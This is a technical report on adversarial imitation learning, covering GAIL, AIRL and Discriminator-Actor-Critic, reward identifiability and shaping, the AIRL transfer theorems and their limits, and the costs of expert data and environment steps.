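# Adversarial imitation learning: recovering rewards from demonstrations, its sample costs and its convergence guarantees

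## What is learned from demonstrations, and what counts as a sample

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent to behave like an expert, using recordings of the expert's behaviour. These methods train a policy, which chooses the agent's actions, alongside a classifier, which estimates whether behaviour came from the expert or the agent. The classifier's estimates serve as the agent's reward, so the agent improves by acting in ways the classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's. The approach took its present form in 2016, and most early experiments used simulated robots.

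People use imitation learning because they can often demonstrate a task more easily than they can write a formula that scores it. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even pushing a peg into a hole needs a complicated scoring rule when it is judged from camera images. Some adversarial methods are claimed to recover the expert's own scoring rule, or reward. Others are claimed to learn from far less experience, or come with a proof that training converges. How much these claims and proofs matter depends on what "reward" and "sample" mean.

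### States, policies and occupancy

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the dynamics) that give the chance of each next state after an action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

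A courier stands at a fork. The north road leads to a depot where a delivery earns a reward of 2, and the south road leads to one where it earns 1. After the delivery, the courier stays in an end state with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for going north and 0.9 for going south, so the optimal policy is always to go north.

Suppose the expert whom we watch goes north only 71% of the time (the odd figure will turn out to have a reason). The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, discounted over time:

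ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

At the fork, the expert's occupancy is 0.71 for north and 0.29 for south. One step later, discounting reduces these to 0.64 for delivering in the north and 0.26 for delivering in the south. The expected return is the sum of each occupancy times its reward, 0.64 × 2 + 0.26 × 1 = 1.54. Dividing 0.71 by the total occupancy at the fork recovers the policy's probability of going north. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build on the one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures. Because of it, a learner that matches the expert's occupancy has copied the expert's policy.

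Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards and fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. Small errors take the agent into states the expert never visited, where the policy has no examples to go on, and the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out this problem and described the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

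### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Many reward functions make the expert's policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, and doubling all rewards doesn't change which policy is best. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to one, while a reward contains |S||A|. Even someone who knows the policy and the dynamics perfectly is therefore short of one equation per state. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists usually supply the missing equations by assuming the reward of one reference action in every state. If that assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but may mispredict behaviour in a new setting.

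One free number per state is exactly what potential-based shaping uses up. Pick any function Φ of the state, the potential, and replace the reward r by

r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over an episode the added terms cancel in pairs, until only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy's return moves by that same amount, so their ranking stays put. The theorem goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999.

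For the courier, let Φ be the best return available from each state: 1.8 at the fork, 2 at the north depot, 1 at the south depot and 0 at the end.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fork, go north | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1.8 = 0 |
| Fork, go south | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.8 = −0.9 |
| North depot, deliver | 2 | 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 |
| South depot, deliver | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

Under the shaped reward, north returns 0 and south returns −0.9, so north is still better by the same margin of 0.9. But the shaped reward no longer gives anything for deliveries and only penalizes going south.

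If a landslide closes the north road, going north ends the day with nothing delivered, and the courier should go south to collect 0.9. An agent that optimizes the shaped reward from the table still gets 0 for going north and −0.9 for going south, so it goes north. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of failure to argue that a learned reward should be "disentangled", meaning that it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set, not only the dynamics of the demonstrations.

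The table in the example stores each reward under a state and an action, so its shaping terms assume the old destinations. If the agent instead recomputed the shaping term from the state it actually reaches, going north would earn 0 + 0 − 1.8 = −1.8, and south would again be the better choice, as the 1999 theorem requires. This fix is mostly theoretical, because no demonstration contains the step from the fork straight to the end, so the data do not constrain the learned reward there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this exact. If a reward may depend on the next state, then even infinite data do not help, because for any choice of values there is a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly and takes those values, on average, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old.

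### Experts who choose at random, a little

An optimal courier never goes south, so the model would assign probability zero to even one recorded trip south, and the inference would fail. The usual remedy is entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The best policy then gives every action some probability, so mistakes are unlikely but not impossible. A weight called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. At zero temperature the agent always takes the best action, and as the temperature grows its choices become closer to uniformly random.

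With a temperature of 1, three equations describe the solution. Gleave and Toyer derive them step by step:

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Q is the soft Q-function, the value of taking action a and then continuing with the entropy-regularized policy. V is a smoothed version of the usual maximum over actions. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). At the fork, Q is 1.8 for north and 0.9 for south, which makes V 2.14, so the expert from the start of the section goes north with probability exp(1.8 − 2.14), or 71%.

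Because the courier chooses randomly, an observer can tell from the 71% how much better north is than south. The gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is 0.9. An optimal courier's choices would show only that north is better. Rawat and Rust show that economists reach the same formulas from different assumptions. In the economists' model, the agent does not value randomness and always takes the best action, but its preferences include random shocks that the observer cannot see.

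Still, the shaping problem remains. Rawat and Rust give the starkest case, the reward log π(a|s), which fits any observed policy perfectly and amounts to the true reward shaped with Φ = V. For the courier it gives −0.34 for north, −1.24 for south and 0 for both deliveries, which are close to the values in the table above. An agent given this reward in a changed environment repeats the expert's habits.

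Maximum causal entropy IRL, or maximum-entropy IRL for short, uses the soft model to learn a reward from demonstrations. In its original form, the designer picks features of behaviour, such as "delivered in the north", and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. A policy that matches the expert's expected discounted feature counts then earns the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are. Many policies may match, so the method chooses the one with the highest causal entropy, which sums the randomness of the action choices given what the agent knows at each moment. Entropy over whole trajectories would also count the randomness of the environment, and would favour gambles. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the matching. The algorithm repeatedly solves the soft equations for the current weights, then raises the weight of each feature that the expert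 shows more often than the resulting policy does and lowers the weight of those it shows less often. Gleave and Toyer show that this is the same as fitting the reward by maximum likelihood, which allows a neural network to replace the weighted sum.

When the procedure is run on the fork with both weights starting at zero, it ends with 0.5 for a northern delivery and −0.5 for a southern one. These values reproduce the 71% exactly, but the true values were 2 and 1. After the landslide, an agent with the learned values would take the closed road rather than make a southern delivery, because it counts that delivery as a loss.

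### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Maximum-entropy IRL takes a lot of computation because every adjustment of the reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Ho and Ermon asked what policy results from inferring a reward and then optimizing it, and whether one could learn that policy directly. They found that the two stages together minimize a distance between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's, minus an entropy bonus. The distance depends on how the inference penalizes complicated rewards. With no penalty, the learner must match the expert exactly. This is useless in practice because a handful of demonstrations covers a tiny part of a large state space, and an exact match would rule out everything outside it.

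They chose a penalty that turns the distance into the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. A classifier can estimate it from samples. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same idea to generate images in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), where a generator learns to produce data that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real data. Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), puts the policy in the generator's place. Write D(s,a) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert (the original paper uses the opposite labels). The objective is

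min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

with H the causal entropy and λ its weight. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D rises on the expert's state-action pairs and falls on the fresh ones.
3. Give every fresh pair the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)), which is high where the discriminator takes the agent for the expert.
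4. Improve the policy by one step of reinforcement learning on that reward.

GAIL uses the discriminator's output as a reward because it cannot backpropagate gradients from the discriminator to the policy through the environment's unknown dynamics. An image generator has no such dynamics between it and the discriminator, so those gradients can train it directly.

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), the expert's share of the combined occupancy. If the learner at the fork starts by choosing each road with equal probability, D is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.50) = 0.59 for north and 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.50) = 0.37 for south, and the rewards are 0.88 and 0.46. The learner therefore shifts north. If it overshoots and goes north 90% of the time, D for north drops below 1/2 and south earns the higher reward. The rewards are equal only when the learner goes north 71% of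 the time, where the two occupancies match and D is 1/2 for every pair.

At that point every step gives a reward of log 2, about 0.69. A new courier trained on this reward has no reason to prefer either road, and with an entropy bonus it would keep choosing between them with equal probability. One therefore cannot extract a reward from GAIL's discriminator, as Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) state in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Stopping early does not help, because before convergence D measures the difference between the expert's behavior and the learner's current behavior, and it tells us nothing about places that neither of them visits. Fu and colleagues' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) addresses this by building a reward into the discriminator.

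The loss does no harm in pure imitation. The imitation gap, which is the difference in expected return between expert and learner, is the sum of (ρ_E − ρ_π) times the reward. When the occupancies match, the gap is zero for every reward, including the unknown true one. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) had already made a similar point about an earlier algorithm, whose policy comes close to the expert's performance even if it never finds the expert's reward. The loss matters when someone wants to reuse the reward elsewhere or infer the expert's aims from it.

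### Three different costs

The "sample efficiency" claimed in this field's papers can refer to expert trajectories, environment steps or, more loosely, computation. A method that uses little of one may use a lot of another.

Expert trajectories are recorded episodes of the expert performing a task, and GAIL needs few of them. Ho and Ermon tested it in 2016 on nine simulated control tasks, using experts they had trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance at every dataset size. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never passed 60%. Behaviour cloning did better on one task, a robot arm reaching for a target, where it needed less data than GAIL.

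Each trajectory in these experiments, however, contained only about 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), who used the same set-up in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, explain that such experiments keep one time step in twenty to make the task harder, and that behaviour cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories. Part of GAIL's advantage therefore appears only when most of each demonstration has been discarded, so a robotics team with complete recordings should expect a smaller advantage.

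Environment steps are the actions that the learner itself takes during training. Behaviour cloning needs none, but GAIL needs about as many as it took to train the expert from the true reward, by Ho and Ermon's own account. Kostrikov and colleagues put the figure as high as 25 million. Taking that many steps is inconvenient in a fast simulator, but on a physical robot it means months of wear, falls and supervision.

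Computation includes updating the networks and, in older IRL, repeatedly solving whole decision problems. It can be the limiting factor even when data are plentiful. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward model with 360 million parameters.

How a method uses environment steps depends largely on whether it learns on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy algorithm learns only from data produced by the current policy, so after each update it discards that data and collects more. GAIL as published works this way. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from actions that an earlier policy chose. The classic example is Q-learning, which after each transition moves its estimate Q(s,a) a little towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′). This update needs only a state, an action, a reward and a next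 state, regardless of who chose the action or when. The algorithm can therefore keep old transitions in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it many times over. Each environment step then contributes to more updates, which requires more computation per step.

Four algorithms for improving the policy recur in the literature. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which GAIL originally used, is on-policy and limits how far each update can move the policy, so that noisy gradients don't ruin it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is also on-policy and gets a similar effect from a simpler objective that removes the incentive for large changes. Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) is off-policy and trains two Q-functions, using the lower estimate to reduce overestimation. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is also off-policy and maximizes the entropy-regularized return, so its policy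 has the exp(Q) form from the fork.

Reusing old data also has risks. Rawat and Rust describe how learning can diverge when it combines off-policy data, a function approximator such as a neural network, and targets that depend on the network's own estimates, a combination Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. The common defence is to compute the targets with a second, slowly changing copy of the network. Adversarial imitation has a further difficulty that ordinary reinforcement learning does not, because GAIL's discriminator is supposed to compare the expert with the current policy, but a replay buffer holds the behaviour of every earlier policy.

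## AIRL: a discriminator that contains a reward

When GAIL succeeds, its discriminator gives every state and action the same score, so it no longer contains information about the expert's aims. Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to keep that information. GAIL's discriminator can be any neural network, but AIRL's has a fixed formula with one unknown part, which can serve as a reward after training.

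### Deriving the reward

The discriminator has the form

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a neural network. The algorithm can look up π exactly, so the discriminator has only f to learn. The learner's reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's odds, and the formula makes this very simple:

log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

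The average of −log π over the learner's own actions is the policy's entropy, so the learner is solving an ordinary entropy-regularized problem with temperature 1 and f as its reward.

For any fixed policy, the best discriminator is the expert's share of the combined occupancy. Setting the formula equal to that share and solving for f gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log[d_E(s) / d_π(s)]

where π_E is the expert's policy, and d_E(s) and d_π(s) are the discounted frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit state s. When the learner matches the expert, the last term is zero and f = log π_E(a|s). If the expert follows the soft model, π_E is exp(Q − V), so f equals Q − V. This difference is the advantage, which measures how good an action is relative to the value of the state.

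Suppose a learner at the courier's fork starts by choosing each road half the time. The best discriminator has f = −0.34 for north and −1.24 for south. Subtracting log 0.5 gives rewards of 0.35 and −0.55, so the learner shifts north. Once it goes north 71% of the time, both rewards are zero and D is 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL. But f is still −0.34 and −1.24, and we can read these values directly from the discriminator.

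The updates to f also resemble those of maximum-entropy IRL. Each update raises f on the expert's state-action pairs, weighted by 1 − D, and lowers it on the learner's pairs, weighted by D. If f is an advantage function and the policy is optimal for it, both weights are 1/2 and the update points in the same direction as the maximum-entropy update. Gleave and Toyer prove this for deterministic environments without discounting. They add that f may never be an advantage function during training, so the result helps explain why AIRL often works but doesn't show that it converges.

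Finn and colleagues had already proposed this formula in 2016 for whole trajectories, with f scoring an entire episode. When Fu and colleagues tested that version, which they call GAN-GCL, it failed on all but the simplest imitation task because a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories easily overfits. Applying the formula to single steps fixed this but made the method less rigorous. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that an exact classifier for one step would have to account for every history that could have led there. Kang defends the single-step formula as a substitute on the grounds that it leads to the right policy objective and a gradient of the right form.

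So far, though, the reward that AIRL recovers, log π_E, contains little new information. Kang notes that it is just the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which economists estimate directly from the data. Behaviour cloning also estimates them, without any environment steps. An agent trained with log π_E as its reward copies the expert's policy under any dynamics, because the soft value of every state is log Σₐ π_E(a|s) = log 1 = 0, so no next state is worth more than another.

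### Splitting off the shaping

Fu and colleagues therefore build potential-based shaping into f:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g and h are separate functions, trained together as parts of the discriminator. The function h is meant to absorb the shaping and leave the true reward in g. After training, one discards h and trains new policies on g alone.

In a deterministic environment with a reward that depends only on the state, the advantage has the same form:

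A(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

One obvious solution is g = r and h = V. If the courier's delivery rewards of 2 and 1 are placed in the depot states, the soft values are 2.14 at the fork, 2 and 1 at the depots, and 0 at the end. For the step north, f is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2.14 = −0.34, as it should be. The discriminator could not distinguish this solution from any other g and h that produce the same f, so it matters whether others exist.

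The formula also allows g to depend on the action, but then g can equal the whole advantage while h stays at zero, and the problem returns. The claims about transfer therefore apply only when g depends only on the state.

### The theorems and the condition behind them

Two theorems support the restriction to states. Both assume that the true reward r(s) depends only on the state, and the first also requires the dynamics to be decomposable, which means that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can reach each of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

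Theorem 5.1 shows that if the dynamics are decomposable and a learned state-only reward r′(s) produces the same optimal policy as r(s), then r′ is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. Conversely, Theorem 5.2 shows that a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state.

Decomposability can fail in simple environments. Gleave and Toyer give the example of two states that always lead to each other. No state can reach both in one step, so they are not linked. On a grid where every move goes to an adjacent cell, the cells split into two unlinked groups, like the colours of a chessboard. Adding an action that stays in place makes both environments decomposable. Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as the MuJoCo robot simulations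 do.

The courier's environment also fails. The fork leads to both depots, so the depots are linked, but no state leads to both a depot and the end. Adding the same number to both delivery rewards therefore does not change the behaviour. Rewards of 2 and 1 explain the 71% exactly as well as 0.5 and −0.5, the values maximum-entropy IRL found earlier. A third road from the fork straight home would link the depots to the end. How often the courier went home empty-handed would then show how much a delivery was worth.

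The proof of Theorem 5.1 takes five steps.

1. Under the soft model, two rewards give the same policy exactly when their Q-functions differ by a function of the state. Call it u, so that Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − u(s).
2. Substituting this into the soft equations gives r′(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s′) | s,a] − u(s).
3. Nothing in this equation depends on the action except the expectation. The expected value of u after leaving s must therefore be the same for every action.
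4. Hence all the states that can follow s have the same u.
5. Links spread this equality to every state, so u is a constant c and r′(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c. The two rewards differ by a constant, which does not affect the optimal policy under any dynamics.

The fourth step needs deterministic dynamics. If each action leads to a single state, the expected value of u is its value at that state, so equal expectations mean equal values. If an action can lead to several states, the expectations can be equal even when the values differ. Theorem 5.1 is stated without this restriction, but Gleave and Toyer restate it for deterministic dynamics only. Fu and colleagues also assume deterministic dynamics when they prove, by a similar argument, that AIRL's g and h converge to r and V up to constants.

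The proof of Theorem 5.2 uses an example with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both states then lead back to S. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B. A shaped reward gives these amounts one step earlier, +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b, and produces the same behaviour. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent with the shaped reward keeps choosing a and returns to B every time.

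As worded, Theorem 5.2 is too broad. It covers rewards that depend on the next state, but adding a shaping term recomputed from the state actually reached introduces that dependence and still preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics. Gleave and Toyer prove this for soft policies too. The theorem is correct for rewards that depend only on the state and action, and a shorter argument proves it. If actions don't affect the next state, the soft policy is uniform under a state-only reward but not under a reward that favours any action.

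### Two states and a coin toss

A small example calculated for this report shows that Theorem 5.1 fails without deterministic dynamics. It has two states, and every action in either state leads to each state with probability 1/2. Both states can be reached from either one, so they are linked and the dynamics are decomposable.

Suppose the true reward (1, 0) gives 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. Actions have no influence, so the expert chooses uniformly at random. An expert with the reward (0, 1) does the same. Both rewards depend only on the state and explain the behaviour perfectly, yet they do not differ by a constant.

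In the notation of the proof, u is 1 in the first state and −1 in the second. Its expected value after any action is 0, so the third step holds. The fourth step fails because the two successor states have different values of u. This mistake matters when the environment changes, because if the agent gains an action that lets it stay in its current state, maximizing one reward keeps it in the first state and maximizing the other keeps it in the second.

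With two states, the result fails only when the expert's actions have no effect on the next state, which might seem a trivial case. If the choice of action shifts the odds even slightly in either state, the result holds. With three states, it can fail even when actions do have an effect. Suppose that in every state one action leads to the first, second and third states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. We can infer from the expert's choices how much better the first state is than the second, but we learn nothing about the third, because both actions lead to it with probability 0.2.

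Kang shows that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only potentials Φ for which Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′) | s,a] does not depend on the action. Decomposability guarantees this condition when the dynamics are deterministic, but not when they are stochastic. Later work on AIRL instead proposes a rank condition on the transition probabilities, and other research tries to get the missing information from demonstrations in several environments.

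Random transitions also cause a problem for the discriminator. With a state-only g, f depends on the state and the next state but not on the action. Gleave and Toyer note that two actions can lead to the same next state and still have different advantages, in which case no choice of g and h makes f equal to the advantage. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage in such environments. This is a reasonable heuristic, but their proof does not cover it. Kang concludes that AIRL recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches the exact optimum; if any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

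### The original transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on randomly generated decision processes with 16 states and 4 actions, where the only reward was 1 for leaving one particular state. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the state-action version learned a shaped one. If the random transition matrices were stochastic, as the description suggests, the convergence proof does not cover the state-only version's success. The success is still unsurprising, because random matrices would almost never have the coincidences that make Kang's criterion fail.

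Two harder tests used simulated bodies. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going around a wall. The opening was on the left during training and on the right at test time. In the second, a four-legged robot called the "ant" learned to run forwards, and then the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs. For AIRL and GAN-GCL, they trained a new policy in the changed environment using the reward learned in the old one. For GAIL, they transferred the policy itself. The scores are average true returns over five runs.

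| Method | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, transferred policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The ant learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, which no other method achieved, but it reached only 41% of the score obtained with the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour in these tests as "optimal or near-optimal", which fits the maze result much better than the ant result.

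The GAIL row is a weak comparison because a fixed policy could not adapt to the missing pair of legs, while AIRL's agent trained again from the start. The state-action version of AIRL is a better control because it received the same retraining and still failed. The two AIRL rows are therefore the best evidence that restricting the reward to states, and not just retraining, produced the transfer.

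A separate set of runs in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) supports the result. On the disabled ant, state-only AIRL scored 175.51, again 41% of the 432.66 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. State-action AIRL scored 46.12, which is far lower but not a complete failure. In the maze, state-only AIRL scored −8.07, state-action AIRL scored −19.28, and the policy trained on the true reward scored −4.98.

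Other methods have since done better on the ant. *f-IRL* (2020), whose method matches how often the expert visits each state, reports 232.5, but that is its best run, while the AIRL score it compares against is the original five-run average. A maximum-entropy IRL baseline in the same comparison scored 145.5, slightly more than AIRL, which suggests that transfer on this task does not depend on AIRL's discriminator. *f-IRL* also notes that the number of demonstrations behind AIRL's transfer results is unknown, so we can't tell how much expert data AIRL needed to learn a reward that transfers.

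Two details of the original set-up may have helped. In the robot experiments, the reward g was linear and only h was a neural network. The discriminator also trained on samples from the previous 20 iterations of the policy, not just the latest. Fu and colleagues explain that a learned reward tends to describe good behaviour only near the current policy and to "forget" the signal it gave earlier ones. A new policy starts out behaving badly, so it needs a reward that still works for bad behaviour.

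### Plain imitation

When the environment did not change, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally. Fu and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward, and again averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
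| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

Fu and colleagues take this as evidence against the belief that IRL is a less efficient way to imitate an expert than copying the expert directly. But only the state-action version performed about as well as GAIL, and its rewards did not transfer. The state-only version did slightly worse on three tasks and got less than half the score on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Someone who wants both good imitation and a reward that transfers may have to train two models.

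### From robots to video games

A year later, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) ran the first tests of AIRL on images in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*. An Atari game, after the usual preprocessing, has 28,224 input dimensions, compared with 376 for the simulated humanoid. They replaced AIRL's networks with convolutional ones, which suit images, and used PPO to train the policy. This basic version never beat random play on Atari games.

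Part of the problem was overfitting. The discriminator trained on only eight expert trajectories and 1,024 steps of the learner's play at a time, and it could memorize the expert's frames without learning what made the play good. To measure this, Tucker and colleagues tested it on new trajectories from the same expert. A discriminator that could no longer separate the two players should have attributed about half of these to the learner, but the actual rate was well above half when the training set was small.

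They tried three remedies: training the discriminator on several recent batches of the learner's play, rescaling the reward after each update to keep it from drifting, and compressing the images with an autoencoder, a network that learns a short description of each frame. The extra batches helped the most. With them, AIRL came close to the expert on Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks. On Enduro, an Atari racing game, the agents learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars. They scored some points, while basic AIRL and random play scored zero and the expert scored over 400.

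Later papers have cited these results in opposite ways. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) cites them as showing that leading IRL methods fail on Atari, even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. Gleave and Toyer cite them as a success on "some Atari games". The Enduro scores fit the first description better. The results don't establish whether the reward was recovered, because Tucker and colleagues scored the policy trained alongside the reward and did not train a new one on the finished reward.

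### AIRL in 2026

Recent papers still describe AIRL mainly as a way to learn rewards that transfer. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) says that AIRL's structure lets it recover a reward "disentangled from environment dynamics", but does not list the conditions under which this holds. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) calls AIRL's reward more generalizable than GAIL's, and warns that the method may require a lot of computation.

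Two papers disagree about how well AIRL handles imperfect demonstrations. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* lists lower sensitivity to them as an advantage of AIRL, while *Imitating the Imperfect* says that AIRL presumes expert demonstrations and cannot handle a mixture of demonstrators of unknown skill. The derivation favours the second view, because at the optimum f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, including any bad habits. The soft model allows for occasional mistakes that become rarer as they lose more reward, but it represents a consistent mistake as a preference.

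A test on Arctic shipping routes complicates the contrast with GAIL. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) froze several learned rewards and trained new agents on each to reach destinations held out from the training data. Agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 59% for a more flexible, nonlinear version of AIRL, 62% for GAIL's frozen discriminator and 9% for random play. In theory, GAIL's discriminator converges to D = 1/2 everywhere, which would leave new agents no signal to learn from, so presumably this one had not converged. The form of the reward mattered more here than the choice between AIRL and GAIL, although new destinations are a milder test than new dynamics.

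The open-source Python library imitation implements AIRL. Its documentation page, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, requires the expert to be stochastic. This is necessary because f converges to log π_E, which is infinite for an action that the expert never takes. The library keeps a shaped reward, corresponding to f, for training the policy and an unshaped reward, corresponding to g, for later use. The sample program does not make the reward state-only, so a user who wants the transfer guarantee has to set that separately.

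The sample program also gives an idea of how much data training needs. It trains an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, one of the simplest tasks in reinforcement learning, from 60 or more expert episodes. According to a comment in the code, the agent needs two million environment steps to match the expert.

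## Discriminator-Actor-Critic: reusing old experience to cut environment steps

Two million steps to learn to balance a pole would be impractical on a physical machine, and harder tasks need many more. Kostrikov and colleagues designed Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) in 2018 to need fewer. DAC trains both the discriminator and the policy from a replay buffer. It also corrects a fault in how GAIL and AIRL treat the end of an episode, which can make an agent prolong the episode or end it early regardless of what the expert did.

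### How many steps GAIL used

On most of the MuJoCo simulated robots, GAIL could learn from about 200 expert transitions, taken from four trajectories, but it used as many as 25 million environment steps. Kostrikov and colleagues reduced this to about 10 million by replacing TRPO with PPO.

The 25 million steps match the training budget that Ho and Ermon set for four of their simulated robots, 500 iterations of 50,000 steps each. The humanoid got 1,500 iterations, or 75 million steps, and the cart-and-pole task got 1.5 million steps. These are upper limits on the steps needed, since an agent may have matched the expert long before training ended. Still, GAIL gets very little out of each step, since it makes only 500 policy updates in 25 million steps.

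### Rewards that favour staying or leaving

Ending an episode is equivalent to receiving a reward of zero at every later step. Whether ending early increases the agent's return therefore depends on the rewards it would get by continuing, which depend on the formula that turns D into a reward. Three formulas are common.

| Reward | Range | Value at D = 1/2 | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | never negative | 0.69 | prolong the episode |
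| log D | never positive | −0.69 | end the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | any number | 0 | end the episode while D is below 1/2 |

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with the reward −log(1 − D) using three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A discriminator trained to its optimum on these two trajectories gives the following rewards.

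| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of learner's steps | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With γ = 0.99, the two returns are

expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

learner: 0.693 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

So the detour pays. For the expert's route to win, the reward for going from 1 to 2 would have to be below (1 − γ²)/γ × 1.099 = 0.022, about a thirtieth of its actual value. Going back and forth forever would pay even better, 34.8 in total. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base scales every reward equally, so the comparison stands.)

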